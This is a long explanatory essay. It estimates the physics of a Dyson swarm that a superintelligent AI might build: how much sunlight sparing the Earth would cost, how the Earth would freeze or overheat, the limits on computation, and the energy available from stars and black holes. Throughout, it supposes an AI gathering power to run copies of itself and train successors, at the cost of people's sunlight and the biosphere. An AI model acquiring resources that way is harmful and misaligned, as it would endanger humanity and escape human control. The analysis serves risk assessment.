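People could survive on less by growing food under lamps. A reviewer of Clamons's article says that the best plants, in the best conditions, turn about 1 per cent of the light they receive into plant matter. At that rate, producing 800 GW of food would take at least 8 × 10^13 W of lamplight, or four times humanity's present energy use. That much light might feed people in sealed buildings, but it would not sustain the forests or life in the seas.

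### One part in 2.2 billion

At the Earth's distance d, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd^2. The Earth, with radius R, intercepts a disc of it, so its share is

πR^2/(4πd^2) = (6.37 × 10^6)^2/(4 × (1.496 × 10^11)^2) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or one part in 2.2 billion. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same fraction on its website, but the percentage next to it is 100 times too high.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky treats this share as the sunlight a swarm would give up by leaving a hole to keep the Earth lit. He compares it to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is the same share. However, a simple hole would let out much more sunlight than that, because most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth.

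### The size of the hole

A hole 2,500 km in radius in a swarm at Mercury's distance would let through all of the Earth's sunlight only if the Sun were a point. The Sun is 1.4 million km across, so people on the Earth would see only about a 30,000th of its face through the hole. Midday would be about 13 times as bright as a full Moon.

To give the whole day side normal sunlight, the hole must let through every straight line from the Sun's disc to the Earth's. Together these lines form a beam that narrows from the Sun's radius, R_S, to the Earth's. At a distance r from the Sun,

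hole radius = R_S(1 − r/d) + R(r/d).

At Mercury's average distance, r/d is 0.387 and the hole has a radius of 4.3 × 10^8 metres, slightly more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The share of the Sun's output that passes through is

(4.3 × 10^8)^2/(4 × (5.79 × 10^10)^2) ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5.

That is about 5 × 10^21 W, of which only one part in 30,000 reaches the Earth. The wattage is a geometrical estimate made for this comparison, not a published figure. It would raise Arnault's bill from $77 to about $2.3 million, which is still only 0.0014 per cent of his fortune. Whether an AI would give up that much sunlight depends on its goals.

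The cost falls quickly if the swarm is farther from the Sun.

| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Radius of the hole | Share of the Sun's output lost |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the Earth's distance | 630,000 km | 4.4 × 10^-4 |
| Mercury's distance | 430,000 km | 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| Venus's distance | 200,000 km | 8 × 10^-7 |
| 99 per cent of the Earth's distance | 13,000 km | 2 × 10^-9 |

A larger swarm needs more material, however. At Venus's distance it would have 3.5 times the area of one at Mercury's.

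### Keeping the hole in line with the Earth

The hole must also follow the Earth around the Sun. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this is possible but hard, because collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster than the Earth. At Mercury's distance, they travel at about 48 km per second, while the line from the Sun to the Earth moves at only 11.5 km per second. A hole that moved with them would drift out of line within hours.

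Collectors could instead turn edge-on while passing between the Sun and the Earth, then turn back. A collector orbiting in the same plane and direction as the Earth would take up to 6.5 hours to cross and would do so every 116 days. The swarm would still lose 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output, but no orbits would have to stay empty. If each collector covered a square kilometre, about 6 × 10^11 of them would be edge-on at any moment, and tens of millions would have to turn every second.

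Another option is to leave a permanent gap all the way around the swarm, since the Earth always stays in nearly the same plane. The gap would have to extend 430,000 km on either side of that plane. It would let out 0.74 per cent of the Sun's light, more than 500 times as much as the moving hole. Collectors in ordinary orbits could not stay out of the gap, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the Earth's plane twice or lies within it.

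The parallel orbits that McInnes suggests for avoiding collisions could solve this problem. Light pressure would hold each collector's orbit above or below the Sun, so that the collector never crossed the gap. But collectors near the top and bottom of the swarm would barely orbit, so they would have to be almost as light as hovering mirrors, which weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre.

Light pressure could also slow the collectors down until they kept pace with the Earth. For a collector at Mercury's distance to take exactly a year to orbit, light pressure must cancel

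1 − (r/d)^3 = 1 − 0.387^3 ≈ 94 per cent

of the Sun's pull. A perfect mirror would have to weigh about 1.6 grams per square metre, less than a two-thousandth of the weight of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors. The hole would then stay in place without any collectors turning.

### Sending light to the Earth

The question page *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* mentions a commenter's suggestion that an AI kind enough to leave the Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources. A simple mirror in the swarm could not do this efficiently. Light from opposite edges of the Sun reaches the mirror at slightly different angles, so the reflected beam would spread to more than a million kilometres in radius before reaching the Earth.

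Lasers can make much narrower beams. Suppose the swarm turned a third of the sunlight it caught into electricity, and lasers turned half of that into visible light. Replacing all 1.7 × 10^17 W of the Earth's sunlight would take about 10^18 W of captured sunlight, or 2.7 × 10^-9 of the Sun's output. That is about a 5,000th of what the swarm would give up by leaving the hole, though both efficiencies are guesses. The Earth's daylight and weather would also depend on the lasers working without a long interruption.

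### Freezing in shadow

Climate models show how fast the Earth would freeze if a swarm took its sunlight without replacing it. In *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, Voigt and Marotzke (2009) started a model of the atmosphere and oceans from the pre-industrial climate and suddenly reduced the sunlight.

| Sunlight remaining | Time until ice covers all the oceans |
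|---|---|
| Almost none | 14 years |
| 50 per cent | about 36 years |
| 75 per cent | about 110 years |
| 91 per cent | 480 years |
| 94 per cent | not within 1,000 years |

In this model, the threshold for complete freezing lies between 91 and 94 per cent of present sunlight. *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (Obase, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) used a different model, in which the oceans froze after about 1,330 years at 94 per cent. At 96 per cent they did not freeze within 2,000 years, although the ice was still slowly spreading. Obase and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models mainly to how strongly growing ice cools theirs by reflecting sunlight.

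Losing around 6 per cent of its sunlight for many centuries might therefore be enough to freeze the Earth. A swarm that doubled every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, would go from blocking 6 per cent of the light to all of it in less than three years. Crops would fail in the first dark season, and the world's grain stocks would last only a few months, so most people would starve long before ice covered the oceans.

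Returning the light in time could reverse the freezing. When Voigt and Marotzke restored full sunlight to a model Earth with ice over 88 per cent of its oceans, the ice melted, because a narrow strip of open water near the equator was enough to start the thaw. After the last open water freezes, the ice gets much thicker. In the simulation by Obase and colleagues, it was close to 150 metres thick after 1,700 years.

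### Overheating from infrared

A real swarm would probably replace some of the lost sunlight with heat. Dyson pointed out that a shell around a star would radiate as much energy as the star, but in the far infrared. The Earth would then receive about as much energy as it does now, but in a form that plants cannot use.

The Earth's temperature would depend partly on where the infrared is absorbed. The Earth reflects very little infrared, so it could absorb up to 340 W per square metre instead of the 240 it now absorbs from sunlight. If the upper atmosphere absorbed all of it, the surface would settle near 278 K (5 °C), the temperature at which a black surface radiates that much. If it all reached the ground, today's greenhouse effect would warm the surface to about 314 K (41 °C). If the swarm sent a third of its energy elsewhere, the range would be about −22 to 11 °C, so even then the Earth,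 though dark, might not freeze.

A hole in the swarm would bring back daylight but make overheating worse. The Earth would absorb its usual 240 W per square metre of sunlight through the hole and another 227 to 340 W per square metre of infrared from the collectors around it. By the same rough estimates, this would warm the Earth by 35 to 71 K. *If Anyone Builds It* is therefore right to add that the infrared "would cook Earth if it weren't carefully aimed", so sparing the Earth would require directing the infrared away from it as well as leaving a hole.

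A shield between the Earth and the swarm could keep the heat out. *Starshades as technosignatures in direct imaging phase curves* (2025) considers how a civilisation could protect its planet from its brightening star by putting a reflective shade at the inner Lagrange point. For the Earth, this point is about 1.5 million km towards the Sun, and an object there can orbit the Sun in step with the Earth.

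To block the swarm's infrared but let sunlight through, the shade would have to be a ring. A swarm at Mercury's distance would span about 46 degrees of the Earth's sky, so the ring would need an outer radius of about 640,000 km and a hole 13,000 km in radius. Its area would be about 1/33,000 of the swarm's, so it would add little to the material needed. But most of the ring would be far from the Lagrange point, and its builders would have to steer it constantly.

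### Peters's swarm outside the Earth's orbit

A swarm farther from the Sun than the Earth would not block any of the Earth's sunlight, but its inner side would radiate heat towards the Earth. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) studies this for a swarm of silicon solar cells. It uses an energy balance to find the cells' temperature, which determines how efficiently they can work and how much infrared reaches the Earth.

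According to pv magazine, Peters treats the cells as a grey body, which absorbs only part of the radiation it receives, and gives them a black outer layer to shed heat into space. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere would reach about 400 K and could convert at most 25 per cent of the light. Peters concludes that only a sphere outside the Earth's orbit could keep the cells cool enough to work well and still let life survive on the Earth. Even then, people would need some way to control the planet's temperature.

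His best-known result is that a complete swarm would warm the Earth by 140 K, but accounts differ on where that swarm would be. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts it outside the Earth's orbit, while Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) puts it inside.

Conservation of energy rules out the second version. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit cannot send out more power than the Sun does, so by the estimates above it could warm the Earth by at most about 26 K. A swarm outside the Earth's orbit can do much more, because its inner faces also heat one another and the space within becomes like an oven. Without sunlight, everything inside would settle at the swarm's own temperature, T. Adding the sunlight that now keeps the Earth at 288 K gives

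(Earth's temperature)^4 = 288^4 + T^4.

| Distance of a complete swarm | Swarm's temperature | Warming of the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Just outside the Earth's orbit | 394 K | 131 K |
| 2.13 times the Earth's distance | 270 K | 44 K |
| Jupiter's distance | 173 K | 9 K |
| Saturn's distance | 128 K | 3 K |

These figures are for a swarm in which all the captured energy becomes heat, and they leave out the extra water vapour in a warmer atmosphere. Using Peters's 400 K instead of 394 K changes the first row to 137 K. The 140 K is therefore consistent with a complete swarm just outside the Earth's orbit, as Universe Today reports. The warming would be much smaller if the swarm were farther out.

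Peters's compromise is a partial swarm beyond Mars, at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22 per cent of the sphere at that distance and turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity. This comes to 1.56 × 10^25 W, about 800 billion times humanity's present energy use. The swarm would warm the Earth by less than 3 K.

The swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. That is 0.46 kg per square metre of the swarm, or a layer 0.2 millimetres thick, about as thick as an ordinary solar cell. Mercury probably holds only about a fifth of the silicon needed, because most of the planet is metal. Thinner cells would need less silicon.

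The low warming also seems to depend on the black outer layer. If the panels radiated equally from both faces, the formula above would give about 5 K of warming. To stay below 3 K, they would have to radiate more than two-thirds of their heat outwards.

A shade at the inner Lagrange point could cancel the last 3 K of warming by blocking about 4 per cent of the Earth's sunlight, which would take roughly six million square kilometres of material. If a complete swarm lay just outside the Earth's orbit, the surface would heat to the swarm's temperature of 394 K (121 °C) even if the shade blocked all sunlight.

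## How much computation a star's energy can support

Even Peters's partial swarm would supply about 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. An AI could use nearly all of it for computing, which would let it run more copies of itself, test more designs or train better successors. The benefit of more power, and whether it ever levels off, depends on how much computing each joule can support.

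### The Landauer limit

Computers constantly overwrite old results to make room for new ones. Overwriting a bit erases the record of whether it was 0 or 1. Erasing a bit releases at least a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who described it in a 1961 paper.

A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the minimum comes from. A thin wall divides the box, and the bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone removes the wall and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule must be on the left, wherever it started. At temperature T, one molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Squeezing it from the full volume V into half of it therefore takes the work

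W = ∫ (kT/v) dv (from V/2 to V) = kT ln 2.

The molecule ends at the same temperature, so its average energy is unchanged and all the work leaves the box as heat. Gurses counts states and finds the same minimum for any other device. Gurses also describes an experiment in which physicists pushed a microscopic bead into one of two wells. The heat released approached the limit as they worked more slowly.

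At 300 K the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 J per bit. The Sun's whole output would therefore allow

(3.8 × 10^26 W)/(2.9 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second.

Wright's 2020 review estimates that a complete Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would run at 390 K and could perform about 10^47 logical operations per second. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) raises this estimate by a third, because a joule of thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than a joule of heat passed to a solid body at the same temperature.

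### Present chips

A modern logic gate uses about 0.65 femtojoules (6.5 × 10^-16 J) each time it switches, about 230,000 times the limit at 300 K. The Sun's entire output could power 6 × 10^41 of these switches a second. Better gates could thus multiply an AI's computing by up to 230,000, while moving from humanity's present power use to the Sun's output would multiply it by 20 trillion.

Reliability accounts for a small part of the gap. Random thermal motion can flip a switch unless an energy barrier holds it in place. Gurses estimates that the barrier must be about 30kT to hold for a second and 71kT to hold for 15 billion years. But 71kT is only about a hundred times the Landauer limit, and a switch that moves slowly enough doesn't have to lose the barrier's energy each time it flips.

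Conventional chips are unlikely to get close to this soon. The industry's roadmap projects 0.33 femtojoules per switch from 2033, which is still half the present figure. The rest of the machine has more room for improvement, since the supercomputer El Capitan uses as much energy for each bit of a result as 400 gate switches do.

### What reversible computing could save

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information. A reversible gate keeps enough of its input for the step to run backwards, and no law of physics sets a minimum heat for such a step.

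Any calculation can run this way. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) explains that the computer stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then retraces its steps, which returns its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. The only unavoidable energy use is then for preparing the input and writing the answer, however long the calculation takes. The computer must have enough memory to hold the intermediate results.

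Heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and correcting the error means erasing the record of it, which takes energy. Wright's 2020 review therefore suggests that even a reversible computer would need a steady supply of power to clear its memory.

Speed costs energy too. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proves that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must release some heat, even if it erases nothing. In the most realistic designs, according to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, the loss per step is inversely proportional to the time t that the step takes. Slower steps waste less energy but allow more time for errors. If friction costs a/t per step and correcting errors costs bt, the total is lowest when

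t = √(a/b), at a cost of 2√(ab) per step.

An AI that was short of energy but had plenty of hardware would run each gate at this speed. To compute faster, it would need more gates and more power to run them.

Suppose instead that it has a fixed number of gates, N, each performing f steps a second. Ignoring errors, the friction loss is af per step, so the total power is P = Naf^2 and the total speed is

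Nf = √(NP/a).

Quadrupling the power would then double the speed. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) derives a similar rule for a solid computer, where the number of gates grows with volume but the heat must leave through the surface. Making the computer ten times as wide speeds up ordinary computing at most 100-fold and reversible computing about 316-fold. This assumes that the gates work independently. Making them communicate and share resources reversibly adds overhead that could make the design impractical.

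Engineers have built small superconducting circuits of this type. Gurses cites a measurement of 1.4 × 10^-21 J per junction at 4.2 K, which is less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. Refrigeration raises the total to between 10^-19 and 10^-16 J, still less than the energy an ordinary gate uses.

### Colder computers need more material

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 10 K could erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. Refrigerating the chips alone saves no energy overall, so the radiators have to be cold as well, and cold radiators must be enormous.

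At 3 K instead of 300 K, each joule could erase a hundred times as many bits, but a sphere shedding 10^26 W would need a radius of 2.3 × 10^15 metres instead of 1.3 × 10^11, and about 300 million times the area. Even at 100 grams per square metre, the colder sphere would weigh more than three Suns. Light from other stars would also keep it slightly warmer than 3 K. Wright's 2020 review takes about 4 K as the minimum in the Sun's neighbourhood. At that temperature, the Sun's output would support about 10^49 operations per second.

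The table applies the same calculation to the Sun's whole output. One astronomical unit (au) is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

| Temperature | Radius of the sphere | Bit erasures per second | Mass at 100 grams per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 au | 4 × 10^46 | 0.2 per cent of Mercury |
| 300 K | 1.7 au | 1.3 × 10^47 | a quarter of Mercury |
| 100 K | 15 au | 4 × 10^47 | 1.1 Earths |
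| 30 K | 170 au | 1.3 × 10^48 | 140 Earths |
| 10 K | 1,600 au | 4 × 10^48 | 36 Jupiters |

For a given power, the temperature falls as the fourth root of the area, so the computing rate rises only as the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the rate therefore takes 16 times as much material. Wright's 2023 paper concludes that builders would usually do best with small, hot spheres. Builders with little material should put it as close to the star as it can survive. In theory, a single collector does the most work at about 1.6 solar radii from the Sun's centre, but any known material would melt there.

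Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, accepts these scaling laws but doubts that matter would be the scarce resource. If energy is scarcer, the best computer is a cold one, because it gets the most computation out of each joule over its lifetime. Garrett imagines thin panels built from icy and rocky debris, 100 to 3,000 au from a Sun-like star. Beyond about 900 au, niobium becomes superconducting without refrigeration, which would remove much of the overhead of superconducting circuits. Such a halo would capture only a small fraction of the starlight, so it would be far lighter than the complete spheres in the table. Garrett admits that nobody can know in advance whether a real civilisation would run short of energy or matter first.

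A colder swarm would compete with people less for sunlight and more for matter. A complete hot swarm close to the Sun would block the Earth's sunlight. A swarm at 100 K would lie well outside the Earth's orbit and warm the planet by only about 1 K. But it would need more than the Earth's mass in material, and the four rocky planets together have only twice the Earth's mass.

Messages also take a long time to cross a very large computer. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, put the delay around a Sun-like star at about 10 minutes, and suggest that delay may matter more than power in determining whether such a machine acts as one mind or a loose federation. Light would take 18 days to cross the 10 K sphere. This would hardly matter for work that splits into independent parts, but a single train of thought using the whole machine would be extremely slow.

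### Matrioshka brains

Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, proposed a computer made of several Dyson swarms, one inside another like Russian dolls. The innermost swarm would run hot, powered by sunlight, and each of the others would run on the heat radiated by the swarm inside it. Bradbury estimated that 10^26 W could support 10^42 operations a second, at 10^-16 J each.

Wright's 2023 paper finds no advantage in nesting for computers that work at the Landauer limit. Suppose the Sun's surface is at a temperature T_S, an inner shell at T_1 and an outer shell at T_2. Their computing rates are

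inner shell: C(1/T_1 − 1/T_S)
outer shell: C(1/T_2 − 1/T_1),

where C = 4L/(3k ln 2) and L is the Sun's output. The T_1 terms cancel in the sum, leaving C(1/T_2 − 1/T_S), which is exactly what the outer shell could do alone. With realistic engines, which waste some of the energy, the inner shell makes the total worse.

However, nesting can help computers that work far above the limit. Their energy use per operation doesn't depend on temperature, so the amount of computation depends on how much useful work the shells can extract from the sunlight. Chips turn their electricity into heat, and a cooler shell farther out can use that heat to generate electricity again. Wright calculates that five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K could together do work equal to 3.6 times the Sun's output, while the work done by a single shell is always less than that output. By the same formula, adding a 1,000 K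 shell inside a 300 K one increases the work by about 60 per cent and the area by less than 1 per cent.

Bradbury's 10^-16 J is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 K, so Wright's objection does not apply to the computer Bradbury described. But computers in the inner shells would have to work at temperatures far higher than today's chips can withstand.

### Room for improvement in software, chips and production

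Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. It measures this in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. The note leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought describes it as rough.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
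|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 |
| More efficient chips | 10^6 |
| More chips, powered from the Earth | 10^5 |
| Still more chips, using all the Sun's output | a further 10^9 |

The gains multiply to 10^23 with energy collected on the Earth and 10^32 with all the Sun's output.

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that training OpenAI's GPT-6, then still unreleased, would take 10^29. If each operation were equally useful in both, software could become 10^5 times more efficient before it matched the brain. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by 10^4 to 10^10. The total would then be between 10^9 and 10^15, and the estimate of 10^12 is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

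The chip figure comes from the Landauer limit. Forethought assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers must erase about ten bits, which would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. At today's efficiency, 10^29 operations take 10^16 J, or 317 MW for a year. At the limit, they would take about 930 kilowatt-hours, roughly a month's electricity for an American household. But an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of gates, so erasing only ten bits would require most of its steps to be reversible. Forethought also thinks current chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, so most of the gain would need a new kind of hardware.

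The production figure assumes that AI chips' share of the world's electricity rises 100-fold and that solar power on Earth supplies 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. That would be nearly 6 × 10^16 W, a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Panels with 20 per cent efficiency could not supply this much even if they covered the Earth and there were no clouds, and covering the Earth would leave no room for farms. An AI that kept the planet habitable would have to move into space long before it gained the full factor of 10^5.

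Better software and chips account for a factor of 10^18 of the 10^23-fold improvement available on the Earth, and neither requires more power. An AI could therefore improve enormously without taking more energy from people. But each improvement would let it do more with every additional watt, and once software and chips had reached their limits, more power would be the only way to keep growing.

### Waiting for a colder universe

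Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a patient civilisation might collect resources and save them until the universe is much colder. The universe cools as it expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years its background temperature will level off at about 3 × 10^-30 K. At the Landauer limit, a joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. The energy in the Earth's mass, if a civilisation could release it all, would then support more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe would today. Sandberg and colleagues call this waiting aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offer it as an explanation for why nobody has seen aliens.

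The full gain is probably not achievable. Below about 10^-8 K, errors would come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not reduce. Sandberg and colleagues consider a computer at that temperature more realistic. It could do about 300 million times as much computation with the same energy as one at today's background temperature.

Bennett and colleagues reply that waiting gains nothing as long as the universe contains matter at different temperatures. Erasing bits takes less energy as the background radiation cools only if the entropy has to go into that radiation, as the proposal assumes. A civilisation could instead put the entropy into its own matter. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and pass the entropy to the cold object. The total number of bits the civilisation can erase this way depends on how far the two objects are from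 equilibrium, which does not change while the sky cools. Waiting would help only after the civilisation had controlled and used up all the matter it could reach.

Neither side's argument gives a civilisation a reason to leave resources for others. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand and gather material before it goes dormant. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible.

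### Diminishing returns from more power

An AI that can build more chips and radiators gains computing in direct proportion to its power. If it cannot enlarge its radiators, more power makes them hotter and each erasure more expensive. Their temperature rises as P^(1/4), so the number of erasures per second rises as

P/T ∝ P^(3/4).

Sixteen times the power then supports eight times the computing. Each additional watt adds less computing than the one before, but it still adds some until the hardware overheats.

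More computing may still help little with some tasks. An AI searching for a secret key by testing every possibility would have twice as many to test for each extra bit in the key. If each test erased one bit at 300 K, the Sun's whole output could power a test of every 181-bit key in a year. Humanity's present power use could do the same for 137-bit keys, so 20 trillion times as much power adds only 44 bits. Even with the Sun's whole output, testing every 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10^22 years, unless the AI found a better method.

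Physics therefore limits how many bits an AI can erase per joule, but it does not set a point at which more power stops being useful. An AI that wanted only to prove one theorem could stop when it had the proof, while one that wanted to run as many minds as possible could always use more power. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, but this is a claim about motives and does not follow from thermodynamics.

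## Using the mass of stars and black holes

An AI that had captured all the Sun's light could still get more power from the Sun's matter, because shining releases only a small part of the energy a star contains. By E = mc^2, the Sun's mass of 2.0 × 10^30 kg is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^47 J, enough to supply its present output of 3.8 × 10^26 W for about 1.5 × 10^13 years.

The Sun will release only a small fraction of its mass-energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy, and only the Sun's core is hot and dense enough for fusion. Over its main sequence, the ten billion years or so in which it steadily fuses hydrogen in its core, the Sun will use about an eighth of its hydrogen and give off 1.2 × 10^44 J, or 0.07 per cent of its mass-energy. It will fuse more as a red giant, but will also lose nearly half its mass to space.

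| Source of energy | Most that it releases, as a share of mass | Years that one solar mass would match the Sun's output | Evidence for the physics | Known engineering route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight during the main sequence | 0.07% | 10^10 | observed | solar collectors |
| Fusion of pure hydrogen | 0.7% | 10^11 | observed in stars | none for ordinary hydrogen |
| Matter falling into a black hole | 5.7–42% | 8 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^12 | observed | none |
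| A black hole's spin | 29% of the hole's mass | 4 × 10^12 | established theory, and probably the source of some cosmic jets | none |
| Hawking radiation | nearly 100% | 1.5 × 10^13 | predicted, never observed | none |

### Luminosity and mass as limits to growth

A swarm of collectors also cannot gather light faster than the Sun emits it, whereas a civilisation that removed the Sun's gas could use it as fast as its machines allowed. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, therefore distinguish two limits to growth. The luminosity limit is the power available from starlight. The mass limit is the total energy in the matter within reach, so a civilisation that uses a power X for a time t must satisfy

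Xt < Mc^2.

Converting one solar mass entirely to energy could supply a hundred times the Sun's output for at most 1.5 × 10^11 years, or about a billion years if hydrogen fusion were the only method available.

The luminosity limit that Haqq-Misra and colleagues draw on their graphs is less sound than the idea behind it. They fit a line through Kardashev's types, so the limit rises with the radius a civilisation occupies. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, their formula gives a limit of 1.5 × 10^30 J a year. The Sun emits about 8,000 times that, so an ordinary Dyson swarm would exceed the limit on sunlight alone.

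They compare five ways a civilisation could grow. It could spread through space without using more energy, use more energy without spreading, or do both while staying below the luminosity limit. It could also become a "stellivore", which feeds on the matter of stars, either early or late in its expansion.

On the early path, the growing energy demand of computing heats the Earth until it becomes a fusion-powered "(post)planet". The civilisation then takes gas from the Sun, and when that runs out it moves to another star. Haqq-Misra and colleagues expect this path to sacrifice the biosphere. On the late path, the civilisation first spreads across the galaxy and keeps copies of itself at many stars. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that using an uninhabited planet, such as Mercury, for industry could protect the Earth while energy use grows.

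They also plot ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now, all below the luminosity limit. They assume in every scenario that humans and the biosphere survive, so the scenarios are not evidence that survival is likely.

### Lifting gas out of the Sun

In 1985, the physicist David Criswell proposed removing gas from stars, a process he called star lifting. The Sun already loses gas in the solar wind. Builders could increase the flow by heating patches of the surface with energy beams, then guide the gas into two jets with a magnetic field. A ring of stations around the Sun's equator would create the field by passing beams of charged particles to one another.

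In Criswell's own version, the operators switch off the current and let the ring fall towards the Sun. When they switch it on again, the magnetic field stops the fall and squeezes gas out at the poles.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) suggests using a Dyson swarm to focus sunlight onto a small region of the Sun until gas there escapes. To escape, the gas would have to reach several million kelvins, but focused sunlight can't heat it above about 5,800 K, so the swarm would need lasers or particle beams instead of mirrors.

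Raising a kilogram of gas from the Sun's surface to a great distance takes at least

GM/R = 1.9 × 10^11 J,

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. Harry's table of escape energies gives about a tenth of this, apparently by mistake. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, use the correct value, but also quote an estimate a hundred times higher for gas driven off as an artificial wind. The higher figure has the same leading digits as the minimum, so it may contain a slip in units.

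Fusing the hydrogen in the lifted gas would release about 2,500 times the minimum energy needed to lift the gas. Hydrogen makes up about three-quarters of the gas, so each kilogram of gas would yield 4.7 × 10^14 J. If the Sun's whole output went into lifting gas without losses, it would lift 2 × 10^15 kg per second. Fusing the hydrogen in that gas would supply nearly 10^30 W, or 2,500 times the Sun's output, and would raise the Kardashev index from 2.06 to 2.40. At that rate, a mass of gas equal to the Sun's would last about 30 million years.

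A sphere would have to be 86 times as wide as Earth's orbit, and more than twice as wide as Pluto's, to shed 10^30 W of heat at 300 K.

Fusion is harder than these energy figures suggest. The Sun fuses ordinary hydrogen so slowly that it produces only 2 × 10^-4 W per kilogram, a ten-thousandth of what a human body produces per kilogram (Vidal and Kadian, 2026, *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*). Experimental reactors use heavier forms of hydrogen that react much faster, but the Sun contains very little of them. Harry proposes fusing helium into carbon and then adding hydrogen, which would release about 0.14 per cent of the fuel's mass. That takes a temperature of about 10^8 K, and in stars the helium reaction happens at densities around ten thousand times that of water.

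### Matter falling into a black hole

Gas usually approaches a black hole with some sideways motion, so it forms a disc around the hole. Friction heats the disc until it shines. As the gas loses energy, it spirals inwards to the last stable orbit, then plunges into the hole. The efficiency depends on how much energy the gas still has when it plunges.

Around a black hole that does not spin, the gas keeps √(8/9), or 94.3 per cent, of its original mass-energy and radiates the other 5.7 per cent. Gas can orbit stably closer to a spinning black hole, so it radiates more. At the maximum spin, it keeps 1/√3, or 57.7 per cent, and radiates 42 per cent.

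The disc's light also pushes the incoming gas outward. For ionised hydrogen, this push balances the hole's gravity when the disc emits 1.3 × 10^31 W per solar mass of the hole (the Eddington limit). The limit still allows very high power. Vidal and Kadian's data include GRS 1915+105, a black hole of 14 solar masses that draws about 10^16 kg per second from a companion star. At the 10 per cent efficiency they assume, it releases 9 × 10^31 W, or 230,000 times the Sun's output.

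This infall of matter, called accretion, is thus a proven way to exceed the luminosity limit. But a black hole would be hard to get, because the nearest known one is about 1,600 light years away and the Sun is too light to collapse into one.

### The energy of a black hole's spin

Up to 29 per cent of a spinning black hole's mass is energy of rotation, which can leave the hole. Pinochet (2025), in *Rotating black holes*, derives this limit from a theorem of Stephen Hawking's, that the area of a black hole's horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, never shrinks. A hole of mass M has a horizon area of 8πG^2M^2/c^4 if it spins as fast as possible, and twice that if it does not spin. If it starts at maximum spin with mass M_i and ends without spin with mass M_f, then

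16πG^2M_f^2/c^4 ≥ 8πG^2M_i^2/c^4, so M_f ≥ M_i/√2 ≈ 0.71M_i.

In 1969, the physicist Roger Penrose described a way to extract energy from a spinning black hole. Just outside the horizon is the ergosphere, where the hole drags space around with it and nothing can stand still. If an object splits there, one piece can fall into the hole with negative energy, as measured from far away. The hole loses that amount of energy, and the other piece escapes with more energy than the original object had. A single split can increase the object's energy by at most 20.7 per cent.

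Le (2026), in *Rarity of rocket-driven Penrose extraction in Kerr spacetime*, simulated 320,000 flights in which a spacecraft fired its exhaust into a spinning black hole. In broad scans, at most about 1 per cent of flights gained energy and escaped. Flights succeeded only when the hole spun at 89 per cent or more of its maximum rate and the exhaust moved at 91 per cent or more of the speed of light. With the best tuning, about 70 per cent succeeded at 95 per cent of maximum spin, so a pilot who could aim precisely would succeed far more often. The required exhaust speed is the greater obstacle, because no known rocket comes close to it.

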